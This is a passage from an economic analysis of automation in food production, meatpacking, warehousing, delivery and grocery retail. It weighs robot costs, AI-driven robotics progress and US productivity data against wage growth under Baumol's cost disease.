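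Factory pilots run for longer. An earlier Figure humanoid worked at BMW's plant in South Carolina for ten months in 2025, placing sheet-metal parts for welding. Salvador reports that it moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour, and that BMW added safety barriers and partitions. Those hours equal roughly three quarters of one full-time job over the ten months. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) quotes a BMW logistics executive as saying in August 2026 that the humanoids on trial there were "still slower than humans".

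Manufacturers shipped about 22,000 humanoid robots worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. According to 古月, only 13 per cent went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehousing and logistics. More than 60 per cent went to entertainment, education and data collection. One robot brand said its machines produce between 50 and 70 per cent of a person's output.

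Buyers usually also have to prepare a robot for each new job. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets customers upload their data and adapt the company's models to their machines. Adapting a model takes less work than training one from scratch, but a small food producer with a dozen products might have to do it more than once.

### When a machine is cheaper than a worker

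A machine that can do a job may still not be worth buying. In the model that Jones and Tonetti use, a firm gives a task to a machine whenever

ψₖ/r ≥ ψₗ/w

Here ψₖ is the machine's output over some period and r is its cost for that period, while ψₗ and w are the worker's output and wage. The machine must produce at least as much per dollar as the worker.

A hypothetical machine costs $150,000, lasts five years and needs $15,000 of upkeep a year, so it costs $45,000 a year, ignoring interest. In full use it does the work of 1.5 people who each earn $40,000, so it replaces $60,000 of wages and saves $15,000 a year. At that rate, a million dollars buys about 33 worker-years of output if spent on machines, compared with 25 if spent on wages.

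If the plant has only enough work to keep the machine busy half the time, the machine replaces $30,000 of wages a year but still costs $45,000. The plant loses $15,000 a year, and a million dollars now buys fewer than 17 worker-years. The machine breaks even at 75 per cent use.

| Situation | Wages replaced per year | Machine cost per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full use on one shift | $60,000 | $45,000 | Saves $15,000 |
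| Half use | $30,000 | $45,000 | Loses $15,000 |
| Full use on two shifts, with no extra wear | $120,000 | $45,000 | Saves $75,000 |
| Full use, but a worker spends a quarter of the day clearing jams | $60,000 | $55,000 | Saves $5,000 |
| Full use, but a new product makes the machine useless after three years | $60,000 | $65,000 | Loses $5,000 |
| Full use where workers earn $20,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 | Loses $15,000 |

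Scale and steady volume matter because the owner pays for the machine whether or not it is running. A factory that makes one product on two shifts can keep it running, but a café that needs potatoes peeled for an hour before lunch can't. A business that could use the machine only half the time would break even only if the purchase price fell from $150,000 to $75,000. Standard products matter too, because a firm that often changes its recipes, packaging or cuts may have to replace the machine before recovering its cost.

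Low wages delay automation for the same reason. In full use, this machine saves money only where workers earn more than $30,000, so a firm might sensibly install it in one country and hire people in another. In half use, the threshold is $60,000. If wages start at $40,000 and grow by 2 per cent a year while the machine's price stays the same, they reach $60,000 after about 20 years. The cost disease therefore creates a growing incentive to automate the work it affects.

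By the same arithmetic, slow robots are sometimes good enough. Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people but thought speed was not the main obstacle, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. At 60 per cent of human speed, a robot working 20 hours does 12 hours of human work, or 1.5 eight-hour shifts. At a quarter of human speed, it does five hours, less than one shift. Both figures assume the owner has 20 hours of work for the robot each day, which is more likely in a warehouse than in a restaurant.

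For humanoids, the price of the robot may matter less than the cost of keeping it working. Salvador reports that the Californian company 1X offers its NEO home robot for $499 a month, about 15 per cent of a $40,000 annual wage. If NEO could do a fifth of a worker's job unaided, it would be good value. But it comes with only basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote human expert to supervise harder chores.

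A dexterous industrial robot hand with touch sensors costs more than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), according to 古月. If each hand lasts three months, using one for a year costs at least $56,000, more than the worker it is meant to replace.

Simpler machines are often an alternative to both humanoid robots and human workers. Ben Armstrong, who runs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, has said that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", according to Carscoops. A chute or conveyor belt may do the same job without any AI.

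### Software around the physical step

Software can cut waste as well as save drivers and cooks time. A kitchen with a better sales forecast prepares closer to the right amount of food, so it throws less away and pays for fewer hours of chopping. Scheduling software can match staff to busy periods, and cameras can spot a bruised apple or a badly sealed packet, although a person or machine still has to remove it from the line.

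These improvements can also make a machine worth buying. At 70 per cent use, the machine in the example loses $3,000 a year. If better scheduling and earlier warning of breakdowns raise its use to 80 per cent, it saves $3,000 a year. The saving is small, but it shows that software can make it worthwhile to move a physical task from a person to a machine without improving the machine.

Standard measures of how far AI can affect an occupation mostly capture this sort of desk work. Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), had people and the AI model GPT-4 rate the tasks in each American occupation. They counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it took without lowering its quality. They estimated that about 80 per cent of workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and about 19 per cent had at least half.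 They found no exposed tasks in 34 occupations, including short-order cooks, dishwashers, slaughterers and meat packers, and people who cut and trim meat, poultry and fish.

The jobs' scores of zero suggest that a restaurant or meat plant would get most of its early gains from AI in the office. They don't show that robots could never do those jobs, because the ratings concerned language models that produce text and code. The ratings also predate experiments such as Apple's, in which a language model moves a robot arm.

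Rivière and Denain classified physical tasks by robots' reliability, speed, cost and ability to cope with new settings. Of the 11 tasks that involved handling objects, only warehouse picking was in full commercial use in February 2026. Robots had managed three others reasonably well in the lab, including folding basic laundry. On five more, they had serious limits even in the lab. The remaining two, assembling flat-pack furniture and cooking simple meals, were at the "early research stage".

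### The case that better AI will soon remove the obstacles

That classification may already be out of date. Some researchers expect general AI models to solve much of the handling problem, and the Apple experiments are good evidence for this view. When Bagherieh and colleagues kept the same control software and changed only the AI model, success on a benchmark of 120 simulated tasks rose from 35 per cent with Claude Opus 4.5 to 83 per cent with Opus 5.5. The team had not trained either model on the tasks, which suggests that better general reasoning can partly make up for the shortage of robot data.

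The system also found methods that nobody had programmed. It pushed a book lying flat on a table to the edge so that the gripper could grip it. It picked up a fruit that was too wide to grasp by pinning it against a heavier object and sliding the gripper underneath. In separate simulated two-armed tasks, keeping notes from practice attempts raised its success rate from 26 to 84 per cent.

Another experiment suggests that some robots can already make the right movements but choose the wrong ones. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), the π0.5 model fully completed 28 per cent of trials alone and 67 per cent when it received directions, such as a click on the correct cup, with no change to the model. The person scoring the trials knew which method was in use, which could have biased the scores, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

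Progress has also sped up. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, across five robot benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent over a year, and then to 43 per cent in the next three months. More data has helped. 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* reports that the company Generalist raised average success on several simple tasks from 64 to 99 per cent after collecting more than 500,000 hours of data. Its next model could attempt a task lasting a few seconds after a single demonstration. In Figure's household test, the full version of the robot succeeded 56 per cent of the time, while a version that had not learned from recordings of people succeeded only 9 per cent of the time.

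Wang expects the problems of contact and touch to be solved within one to three years. Speakers at the forum where Yao gave his estimates thought robots able to follow everyday instructions were two to five years away. Many of these people work for robotics companies and have an incentive to be optimistic, but the recent results make their forecasts hard to dismiss.

Bara (2025) makes a much more pessimistic calculation in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*. In his numerical example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing to automate as an hour of cognitive work, and the supply of computing grows by about 22 per cent a year. Machines can take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after 92. The 80-year gap depends almost entirely on those two rough assumptions. Bagherieh and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of a given level of AI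 capability has been falling about tenfold a year. If that also held for physical tasks, it would take seven years to make up a ten-million-fold difference.

Computing is only part of the problem, though. If faster models cut the reasoning time in Apple's 12 tasks to a tenth, the average task would still take about 90 seconds, down from 280, and the arm would be moving for most of that time. The tasks also used dry objects on a table, and none involved cutting or cooking. Faster reasoning also wouldn't make a robot hand more durable or easier to wash.

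The most capable systems may also take a while to become cheap enough. Playground projects that, if the pace since September 2026 holds, the best system could within a year finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark, for about $12 each. A worker on $40,000 a year earns about $20 an hour, so at $12 a task the robot would be cheaper only for jobs that take a person more than 36 minutes. A tenfold fall in cost would lower that threshold to just under four minutes, still longer than a person takes to trim a chicken thigh or put a meal on a plate.

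## Meat: from live animal to packaged cut

In a large chicken plant, machines do most of the processing until the bird is cleaned and chilled, after which the plant relies heavily on workers with knives. Beef plants rely on workers with knives at almost every stage. Better software has changed this less than you might expect, because animals vary in size, their joints are hard to see, and the meat is too valuable to waste.

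### What machines already do

The table describes common practice in large American plants. Smaller plants do more by hand.

| Stage | Chicken | Pork | Beef |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stunning | Workers hang live birds on a moving line that carries them through electrified water; some plants use gas | Carbon dioxide or an electric current | A worker fires a bolt gun at each animal's head |
| Slaughter | A rotating blade cuts the neck, and a worker deals with any birds it misses | A worker with a knife | A worker with a knife |
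| Removing feathers, hair or hide | Hot water loosens the feathers and rubber fingers pull them out | Machines scald the carcass and scrape off the hair | Workers loosen the hide with knives and a machine pulls it off |
| Evisceration (removing the organs) | Machines | Mostly by hand, with robots for some cuts | By hand |
| Chilling | Cold water or cold air | Cold rooms | Cold rooms, for about a day |
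| Cutting and deboning | Machines cut up many of the birds, but people do much of the deboning | Saws and knives, with some automatic cutting | Mostly by hand |
| Trimming and packing | People trim, machines weigh and wrap | People trim, machines weigh and wrap | People trim, machines weigh and wrap |

The Center for a Livable Future at Johns Hopkins University (2026) wrote that there is "little automation" in poultry plants. That seems to understate how automated plucking and gutting are, but it is more accurate for other jobs the center lists, such as hanging, deboning and packing, where workers repeat the same forceful movements thousands of times a day.

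Chickens suit machines because they are so alike. A company can breed, feed and slaughter a whole flock together, so a machine set up for one bird works on nearly all the others. Cattle vary more. *Consolidation in U.S. Meatpacking* (MacDonald, Ollinger and colleagues, 2000) reports that the largest plants for steers and heifers (young cattle raised for beef) bought from more than 19,000 sellers in 1992. The animals went to market at 950 to 1,250 pounds. Cows and bulls differ enough in shape to need other equipment settings, so plants specialise either in steers and heifers or in cows and bulls.

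Pork and beef lines also spread the cost of each machine over far fewer animals than chicken lines do. A chicken line running at 140 birds a minute handles 8,400 an hour, while a fast pork line handles about 1,100 pigs and a beef line a few hundred cattle.

### Finding a hidden joint

An automatic cutter can measure each carcass before cutting it. Cameras, lasers or X-rays locate the bones, software calculates a path for that carcass, and a saw or knife follows it. Some lamb plants in Australia and New Zealand use X-rays to position their saws. The method works best on a chilled carcass, which is firm enough to keep its shape between the scan and the cut. On softer meat, the machine may also need to measure the force on the blade and change course when the blade hits something hard.

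Cutting a chicken's wing from its body is hard to automate. The knife has to pass between two rounded bones under skin and muscle, and the bones shift as the blade goes in. If the knife hits them, bone chips can end up in the meat. *Towards Automated Chicken Deboning via Learning-based Dynamically-Adaptive 6-DoF Multi-Material Cutting* (Yang, Hu and Ravichandar, 2025) reports that people make this cut by hand on about 300,000 chickens a day in each plant, standing in a room at 4 to 10°C. Engineers have tried to automate the cut since the 1990s, but their machines worked poorly when birds differed from one another.

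Yang and colleagues started with a knife path from an earlier project, based on an estimate of the joint's position from the outside of the bird. They then trained a program in simulation to adjust the knife's position and angle according to the force on the blade. For repeatable tests, they built a model shoulder from two clay balls set 8 millimetres apart in a block of sand. They moved the balls up to a centimetre from where the planned path assumed they would be. A cut counted as a success only if the knife did not cut into bone, or into clay in the model.

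| Test | Fixed path | Adjusted path, no force sensing | Adjusted path with force sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 50 cuts | 20% | 54% | 80% |
| Clay and sand, 20 cuts | 5% | 35% | 75% |
| Real chickens | 10% | – | 50% |

Force sensing clearly helps, but the knife still cut bone in half the real chickens. Some of these failures were slight, and 70 per cent of all cuts, including the clean ones, left less than 0.05 grams of bone fragments. A plant would need a far better rate, since failing on even 1 per cent of birds would mean 3,000 faulty cuts a day.

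The team measured accuracy but not speed or cost. A plant working two eight-hour shifts handles about five birds a second, so if a robot arm took three seconds per bird, the plant would need about 16 arms.

*Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing* (2025) proposes a less ambitious arrangement, in which a robot arm and a person work side by side on the same piece of meat. It suggests that such robots could be cheaper than specialised machinery for small and medium-sized plants. The experts involved preferred keeping a person in the planning process to full automation.

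### Meat left on the bone

A machine can avoid bone chips by cutting further from the bone, but then it leaves more meat behind. A skilled worker feels where the bone is and cuts close to it. So the wages a machine saves have to cover its own cost and the value of any meat it loses.

If a machine leaves an extra hundredth of a pound of meat (about 4.5 grams) on each chicken, a plant that handles 300,000 birds a day would lose 3,000 pounds a day. At the National Chicken Council's average wholesale price for 2025, $1.035 a pound, that would be worth about $3,100 a day, or $776,000 over 250 working days.

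The US Food Safety and Inspection Service, which inspects meat plants, estimates in *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026) that a production worker costs $78,720 a year, including benefits and overheads. The machine would therefore have to replace about ten workers to pay for the lost meat. A machine that recovered an extra hundredth of a pound per bird would be worth $776,000 a year even if it replaced no workers.

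Waste costs more in beef. One per cent of a 700-pound carcass is 7 pounds, worth about $33 at the 2025 wholesale price, enough to pay for more than 50 minutes of a production worker's time. A beef plant can therefore afford to have people cut slowly and carefully, and it has good reason to be wary of a robot whose only advantage is speed.

### Productivity since 1987

Productivity has grown very slowly because so much of this work is done by hand. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026), output per hour in American animal slaughtering and processing grew by 0.3 per cent a year between 1987 and 2025, compared with 2.2 per cent in motor vehicle manufacturing.

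| Animal slaughtering and processing, yearly change | 1987–2025 | 2019–2025 | 2025 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | +0.3% | −0.3% | −2.5% |
| Hourly pay and benefits | +2.9% | +5.8% | +4.2% |
| Unit labour cost | +2.5% | +6.1% | +6.9% |

Over the 38 years, output per hour rose by about 12 per cent while hourly pay nearly tripled, so the labour cost of a given amount of meat rose to about two and a half times its original level. This is close to Baumol's model, because pay rose with almost no productivity growth to offset it.

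The long-run average combines a rise and a later fall in labor productivity. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Productivity for Manufacturing*, an earlier version of the series that sets 2017 at 100, the index rose about 1.2 per cent a year, from 86.9 in 1987 to 112.3 in 2009. It then fell 0.8 per cent a year, to 99.7 in 2024, losing half of the gain.

Total factor productivity stalled even earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Manufacturing* shows it rising from 82.9 in 1987 to 104.9 in 2006, but it was only 105.7 in 2022. So the problem is probably not just that plants stopped buying equipment.

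Productivity figures for single years may be unreliable. Measured labour productivity rose by 8 per cent in 2022 and lost the whole gain within two years, but workers' speed is unlikely to have changed that much. Errors in measuring meat prices could account for part of the swing, because the bureau usually estimates an industry's output by adjusting its sales for price changes.

Productivity in meat plants once grew much faster. Between 1958 and 1982, labour productivity in American meatpacking grew by 3.3 per cent a year, which more than doubled output per hour, and total factor productivity grew by 2.4 per cent a year. The comparison is imperfect because those figures leave out poultry plants, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

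### Why the growth stopped

Part of the earlier growth came from building bigger plants. MacDonald and colleagues found that the largest plants could deliver meat for 3 to 5 per cent less than plants a quarter of their size. Because most of a plant's spending is on animals, this saving is a much larger fraction of the cost of the plant's own work.

*Productivity Growth Patterns in U.S. Food Manufacturing*, which covers individual meat plants from 1972 to 1995, also attributes most of the total factor productivity growth in the top half of plants to increases in scale.

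A company gains from scale once, when it moves production from a small plant to a large one. By the end of the 1990s, four firms slaughtered nearly 80 per cent of American steers and heifers, more than twice their share two decades before. The gains from scale had plausibly largely run out by 2009, but this is only an inference. In 1992 the biggest plants still had lower costs than slightly smaller ones.

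Plants also took on more cutting, having previously shipped whole or half carcasses for butchers to cut up. Boxed beef, which the plant cuts and vacuum-wraps, rose from 9 per cent of cattle plants' shipments in 1963 to 56 per cent in 1992. This added hand work in plants but removed it from shops, so total labour may well have fallen even where plant productivity did not improve.

The shift towards more processing continues. The Poultry Site's *Pilgrim's Pride to invest $75M in Georgia poultry plant* (2026) reports a move to higher-value boneless chicken. But more cutting can't be the whole explanation, because boxed beef had already reached 40 per cent of shipments by 1982, during the years of fast productivity growth.

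Cheap labour probably gave meatpackers less reason to automate. In the 1980s many of them cut wages, and union membership in the industry fell from 46 to 21 per cent of workers. MacDonald and colleagues show that average pay in red-meat plants fell from $9.06 an hour in 1982 to $8.56 in 1992. Consumer prices rose by 45 per cent over the same period, so real hourly pay fell by about a third.

Meatpacking is a clear exception to Baumol's assumption that wages in different industries move together. For a decade, meatpackers avoided the cost disease by paying workers less, which also gave them less reason to buy machines. High staff turnover, which reached 100 per cent a year in some plants, may have hurt productivity too, since new workers need time to learn. Since 2019, however, hourly pay and benefits have risen by 5.8 per cent a year.

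A shortage of cattle is a simpler explanation for the drop in productivity in 2025. Output fell by 3.2 per cent, but hours worked fell by only 0.7 per cent. A plant that is short of cattle still needs someone at each position on the line, so output per hour falls even if everyone works as well as before. If this is the main cause, some of the lost productivity should return when plants are full again.

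### Line speeds

Government limits on line speed are another possible cause. US law requires an inspector to look at every carcass, and most chicken goes through plants with a limit of 140 birds a minute, or less than half a second each. In February 2026, FSIS proposed raising this limit to 175 and removing the limit of 1,106 pigs an hour for pork plants under its newer inspection system (*Constituent Update*, 2026).

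Most EU countries set no fixed limit on poultry line speeds. The National Provisioner, a trade magazine, reports that chicken plants in countries such as Canada, Germany and Brazil process more than 200 birds a minute on the same equipment.

These rules may hold productivity down, but they don't explain why it fell after 2009, because they became looser. FSIS introduced the limit of 140 birds a minute in 2014 as part of an optional new system, and the older chicken systems that remain allow at most 91. By 2024, plants with special permission to run at up to 175 birds a minute slaughtered a third of the country's chickens.

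Faster lines also need more people. FSIS expects a typical plant that speeds up to hire 13 more workers per line on each shift, and labour makes up about 99 per cent of the extra cost. Most of the plants already have machines that can run faster, but not enough workers to handle the additional birds.

A study for FSIS on worker safety supports this. It found no link between the speed of the evisceration line and the risk of muscle and joint injuries, partly because faster plants had more staff at each job. But the risk rose with the number of birds each worker handled per minute. If a plant adds staff in proportion to line speed, hourly output per worker at the hand-work stations stays the same. If it doesn't, output per worker rises, but more workers probably get injured. The Center for a Livable Future opposes the poultry proposal because of the danger to workers and consumers.

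FSIS also modelled the effect on prices. Its middle estimate is a saving of $4.10 per 100 birds and a fall of about 7 per cent in the retail price of chicken, from $2.43 to $2.26 a pound. That price cut is about 20 times the saving. The average chicken yields about 5 pounds of meat, which sells for about $12, so the price cut is worth 85 cents a bird, while the saving is 4.1 cents, or a third of one per cent of the retail price. FSIS asked for comments on how an efficiency gain of 5.8 per cent could lower the price by more than 7 per cent. The 4.1-cent saving seems a better guide to what shoppers might gain, though it comes from the same model.

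### Where the shopper's money goes

Slow productivity growth in meat plants affects shoppers only to the extent that they pay for the work done there. The table breaks down the average retail price of a pound of meat in 2025. The beef is Choice grade, a common supermarket quality. The figures combine prices from the National Chicken Council with US Department of Agriculture cattle values published in Protein Report's *U.S. Choice beef net farm value*.

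| Share of the retail price, per pound | Choice beef | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | $5.02 (53%) | Included below |
| Slaughter and processing | $0.43 (5%) | $1.04 (42%), including the bird |
| Transport, shop and everything else after the plant | $3.94 (42%) | $1.41 (58%) |
| Retail price | $9.38 | $2.45 |

When the USDA Economic Research Service calculates the animal's share of the beef price, it accounts for the parts that never reach the shop. A pound of retail beef takes about 2.40 pounds of live steer, according to the service's *ERS Tracks Meat Prices at the Retail, Wholesale, and Farm Levels* (2015). The service also subtracts the value of hides and other by-products. Chicken companies usually own their birds from hatching to packing, so live chickens have no ordinary market price that would separate the cost of the bird from the cost of processing.

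The 43 cents for processing beef has to cover the packer's wages, energy, packaging, equipment and profit. If packers could halve that amount and passed on the saving, beef would be only 2.3 per cent cheaper. The price of chicken might fall more. If plant labour made up a quarter of the wholesale price, which is a guess, halving that labour cost would lower the retail price by about 5 per cent.

*Meat Industry Price Spreads* (USDA Economic Research Service, 1997) found that the inflation-adjusted gap between the price of an animal and the price of its meat had stayed fairly constant or shrunk slightly over three decades for beef, pork and chicken. The cost disease should widen this gap over the long run, but rapid productivity growth in the earlier years and falling meatpacking wages in the later ones probably both helped prevent that.

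### Why beef became so expensive

Choice beef cost $9.38 a pound in 2025, about $1.15 more than in 2024. The cattle in each pound cost 88 cents more. The gap between wholesale and retail prices grew by 39 cents, and the packers' share fell by 12 cents, from 55 cents to 43.

Processing margins fell in a year when the industry's unit labour cost rose by 6.9 per cent. Even if packers had spent their whole 55 cents a pound in 2024 on wages, that increase would have added less than 4 cents a pound. Meat plants do have the cost disease, but it explains very little of this rise in beef prices.

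The main reason was a shortage of cattle. Years of drought and high feed costs led American ranchers to sell off breeding cows, and the national herd shrank to its smallest size since the early 1950s. Imports from Mexico could not fill the gap. RFD News' *USDA rolls out a third rule under the Packers and Stockyards Act* reports that they stalled during an outbreak of New World screwworm, a parasitic fly whose larvae eat living flesh.

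High prices encourage ranchers to rebuild their herds, but this makes beef scarcer at first. A young female kept for breeding doesn't go to slaughter, and her first calf won't be ready for market for more than two years. The University of Florida's *All About Beef* (UF/IFAS, 2026) reports that demand has stayed strong and that the retail price was $10.12 a pound in February 2026, 17 per cent higher than a year earlier.

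Whether packers or ranchers do well depends largely on whether plant capacity or cattle are scarcer. Smith (2026), in *Capacity Constraints and Beef Price Spreads*, shows that the gap between cattle and wholesale beef prices widened sharply in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic disrupted plants and there were more cattle than they could handle. By 2025 the gap had returned to near its pre-2015 level, because cattle were scarce and packers had to bid against each other for them.

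Chicken prices show how slowly a saving can reach shoppers. The wholesale price fell 23 cents, from $1.17 a pound in May 2025 to 94 cents a year later, according to Protein Report's *U.S. broiler wholesale composite*. But the gap between wholesale and retail prices widened from $1.29 to $1.50 over the same period, according to its *U.S. broiler retail-wholesale spread*, so the retail price fell by only 2 cents a pound.

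## Warehouses, trucks, delivery and shops

After a factory packs a product, the cost of moving it depends mostly on how many other items travel with it. Each worker moves fewer items at a time as the product gets closer to the home. A truck driver hauls tens of thousands of packets at once, a warehouse worker lifts one case at a time, and a courier may drive to a house with a single parcel. Companies now use software to plan most of this movement, but people still do much of the lifting.

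### A packet of pasta on its way to the kitchen

Suppose a one-pound packet of pasta travels 1,000 miles to a supermarket, where it sells for $2. The truck costs $2 a mile, including the driver, and carries 40,000 packets. Other workers cost $25 an hour, including benefits. The working speeds in the table are illustrative round numbers.

| Stage | What software does | What people or machines still move | Speed | Cost per packet |
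|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long haul | Matches loads to trucks, plans routes | A full trailer | 1,000 miles for $2,000 | 5.0¢ |
| Warehouse | Assigns storage places, lists what each shop needs | Cases of 12 | 150 cases an hour | 1.4¢ |
| Shelf stocking | Forecasts sales, orders stock | Cases, then packets | 50 cases an hour | 4.2¢ |
| Checkout | Adds up the bill, updates the stock record | Single packets | 500 packets an hour | 5.0¢ |

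These stages cost about 16 cents in total, not counting the local truck, rent and electricity. Trucking the packet a thousand miles costs the same as checking it out at the till, because the driver carries 40,000 packets at once and the cashier handles them one at a time.

With an online order, the retailer takes on work that the shopper used to do. If a worker costs $25 an hour and picks 100 items in that time, picking a packet of pasta costs 25 cents. If a van and driver cost $35 an hour and make three grocery deliveries in that time, each delivery costs $11.67, or 29 cents per item in an order of 40. Picking and delivery together cost 54 cents a packet, more than three times as much as getting the packet to the shop and through the checkout.

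### What one parcel costs to deliver

Parcel couriers make many more stops an hour than grocery vans, because they don't unload bags of shopping or keep to appointments. With the driver still paid $25 an hour and the van costing $10, the cost per parcel is:

cost per parcel = (driver's pay per hour + van cost per hour) / (stops per hour × parcels per stop)

| Stops per hour | One parcel per stop | Two parcels per stop |
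|---|---|---|
| 10 | $3.50 | $1.75 |
| 15 | $2.33 | $1.17 |
| 20 | $1.75 | $0.88 |
| 30 | $1.17 | $0.58 |

The number of stops depends heavily on how close together the customers live. A courier with five parcels for one street parks once or twice, but spends most of the hour driving if the parcels are for five villages. Fast delivery makes this worse because a company that promises delivery within hours can't hold a parcel until the next day, when there might be another for the house next door.

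Better route planning reduces delivery costs only slightly, because it shortens the driving and not the rest of the stop. A driver who makes 20 stops an hour spends three minutes on each. If one of those minutes is driving and the other two go on parking, finding the parcel and walking to the door, a route that cuts driving time by 10 per cent saves six seconds a stop. The cost per parcel falls from $1.75 to $1.69.

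Rising wages, by contrast, increase the cost of delivery. US couriers' hourly pay and benefits have grown by 3.1 per cent a year since 1987. After ten more years at that rate, a courier would cost about $34 an hour and each single-parcel stop $2.20. To keep the cost per stop at $1.75, the courier would have to make about 25 stops an hour, or one every 2 minutes and 23 seconds.

### Productivity from railroad to checkout

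The table combines two 2026 releases from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. All figures are average yearly percentage changes. The long run is 1987 to 2025, except for warehousing, where the series starts in 1992.

| US industry | Labour productivity, long run | Labour productivity, 2019–2025 | Labour productivity, 2025 | Hourly pay and benefits, long run | Unit labour cost, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
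| Railroads (long-distance) | +3.3 | +2.4 | +11.3 | +3.3 | 0.0 |
| General trucking, long-distance | +1.2 | +1.3 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +1.4 |
| Warehousing and storage | +0.4 | −4.1 | +1.4 | +2.5 | +2.1 |
| Couriers and messengers | −2.3 | −3.6 | −8.5 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| Grocery wholesalers | +0.8 | +0.4 | +2.0 | +3.6 | +2.8 |
| Grocery stores | +0.6 | +0.5 | −3.1 | +3.3 | +2.7 |
| All wholesale trade | +2.4 | +1.3 | +4.4 | +3.9 | +1.5 |
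| All retail trade | +3.2 | +3.7 | +2.9 | +3.3 | +0.1 |
| Online and mail-order retailers | +10.6 | +12.6 | +10.3 | +5.2 | −4.9 |

Except at online retailers, pay grew at fairly similar rates, between 2.5 and 3.9 per cent a year. Productivity growth differed much more, so it accounts for most of the differences in unit labour cost. Baumol's model predicts this pattern, and it is clearer here than in meatpacking, where employers cut real wages for a decade.

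Railroads resemble the saucepan factory in the earlier example. In the 38 years since 1987, their output has risen by about 70 per cent while hours worked have halved. Hourly pay has more than tripled, but the labour cost of a given amount of rail transport is the same as in 1987, before adjusting for inflation. A small crew can run a train of a hundred wagons and add another ten without an extra driver. A truck driver usually hauls one trailer, which limits how far output per hour can rise.

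Couriers' measured output per hour has fallen by 59 per cent since 1987, and their unit labour cost has risen almost eightfold. Baumol's model only needs productivity to grow slowly, but couriers' productivity seems to have fallen, which is odd given that they now have satellite navigation and handheld scanners.

### What the productivity figures miss

Part of the courier decline is probably real. Couriers once delivered mainly to businesses, where one stop might take a dozen parcels, and now make far more trips to homes. The postal service shows the effect of having less to deliver on each route. Its output fell by 7.6 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year, but its hours fell by only 1 per cent because carriers still have to cover their routes.

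As in meatpacking, some of the decline may come from the way statisticians infer output from price-adjusted sales. Suppose a courier used to deliver 100 large parcels a day at $10 each and now delivers 120 small ones at $7, and the price for each size hasn't changed. Sales fall from $1,000 to $840, so measured output drops by 16 per cent even though the courier makes 20 per cent more deliveries. The price index may also not record the improvement when a company moves from two-day to next-day delivery at the same price, but any extra hours its drivers need to work are counted.

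Online shopping also moves work between industries. Official statisticians classify a workplace by the work done there, so an online retailer's separate warehouse may count as warehousing, and its parcel deliveries may count as courier work. Between 2019 and 2025, online retailers doubled their output with slightly fewer hours of work, while hours rose by 48 per cent in warehousing and 35 per cent among couriers.

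A rough correction compares online retailers' output with the hours worked in all three industries. Total hours, estimated from employment in 2025 and the growth in hours since 2019, rose by about 35 per cent. On this measure, output per hour grew by about 7 per cent a year instead of 12.6. This is only a guide, because warehouses and couriers also serve other customers, but online retail still looks very productive.

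Measured productivity in grocery shops leaves out the shopper's own time. When a supermarket employee picks an online order, the employee is paid for work the customer used to do unpaid. Staff hours rise but sales hardly change, so measured productivity falls even though the customer has saved an hour. This may be one reason grocery stores' staff hours rose by 3.5 per cent in 2025 while their output rose by only 0.4 per cent.

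Self-checkout, by contrast, reduces paid hours by having customers scan their own shopping, so productivity can rise without the total work falling. In the pasta example, a cashier costs 5 cents a packet. If one attendant watches six machines and customers scan 200 items an hour at each, the labour cost falls to about 2 cents. The shop saves about 3 cents a packet, less the cost of the machines and any extra theft. If one more packet in a hundred is taken without payment, the shop loses an average of up to 2 cents per packet, which could cancel most of the saving.

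### Amazon's warehouse robots

Amazon has automated warehouses on a larger scale than almost anyone else. GlobeSt's *Amazon boosts warehouse efficiency with robotic overhaul* (2025) dates the effort to 2012, when the company bought the start-up Kiva Systems, and counts 750,000 mobile robots. The fleet has since reached about a million. Most of the robots carry shelves or containers to workers, which saves miles of walking, but people still handle many of the individual items. Amazon's Sparrow robot arm moves single items from containers into the bins that go to packing staff.

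Taking an item out of a crowded fabric bin is hard to automate. BTW Media's *Amazon Robotics at one million machines* describes a trial of a picking robot called Vulcan, which succeeded in 90.9 per cent of its attempts to pull an item out. But the system put off many requests without trying them, and it completed only 4,690 of the 6,561 it received, or 71.5 per cent. The warehouse would still need staff to pick the other 1,871 items, and a way to pass those requests to them.

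Putting items into the bins causes similar trouble. *Stow* (2025) analyses the latest 100,000 attempts by a robot in a large e-commerce warehouse, and reports high success rates when the robot placed an item in free space. It did worse when it had to push other items aside. Sometimes it knocked an item onto the floor or damaged it, and soft items caused errors because their exact shape was uncertain.

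The most quoted estimate of Amazon's expected savings from automation comes from internal documents that the New York Times obtained. According to Fortune's *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (2025), the company's automation team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people by 2027 and to save about 30 cents on each item that Amazon picks, packs and delivers. That would be 1 per cent of the price of a $30 kitchen gadget and 15 per cent of the price of a $2 packet of pasta, though few people order just one packet of pasta.

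eMarketer reports that 1,000 robots at Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, cut staffing needs by 25 per cent, which means each worker handles about a third more items. Amazon estimates that automation there also cut the cost of fulfilling orders by 25 per cent. Outsiders can't check that figure properly because, as BTW Media points out, Amazon's filings don't separate what it spends on robots, maintenance or the staff who deal with robot failures.

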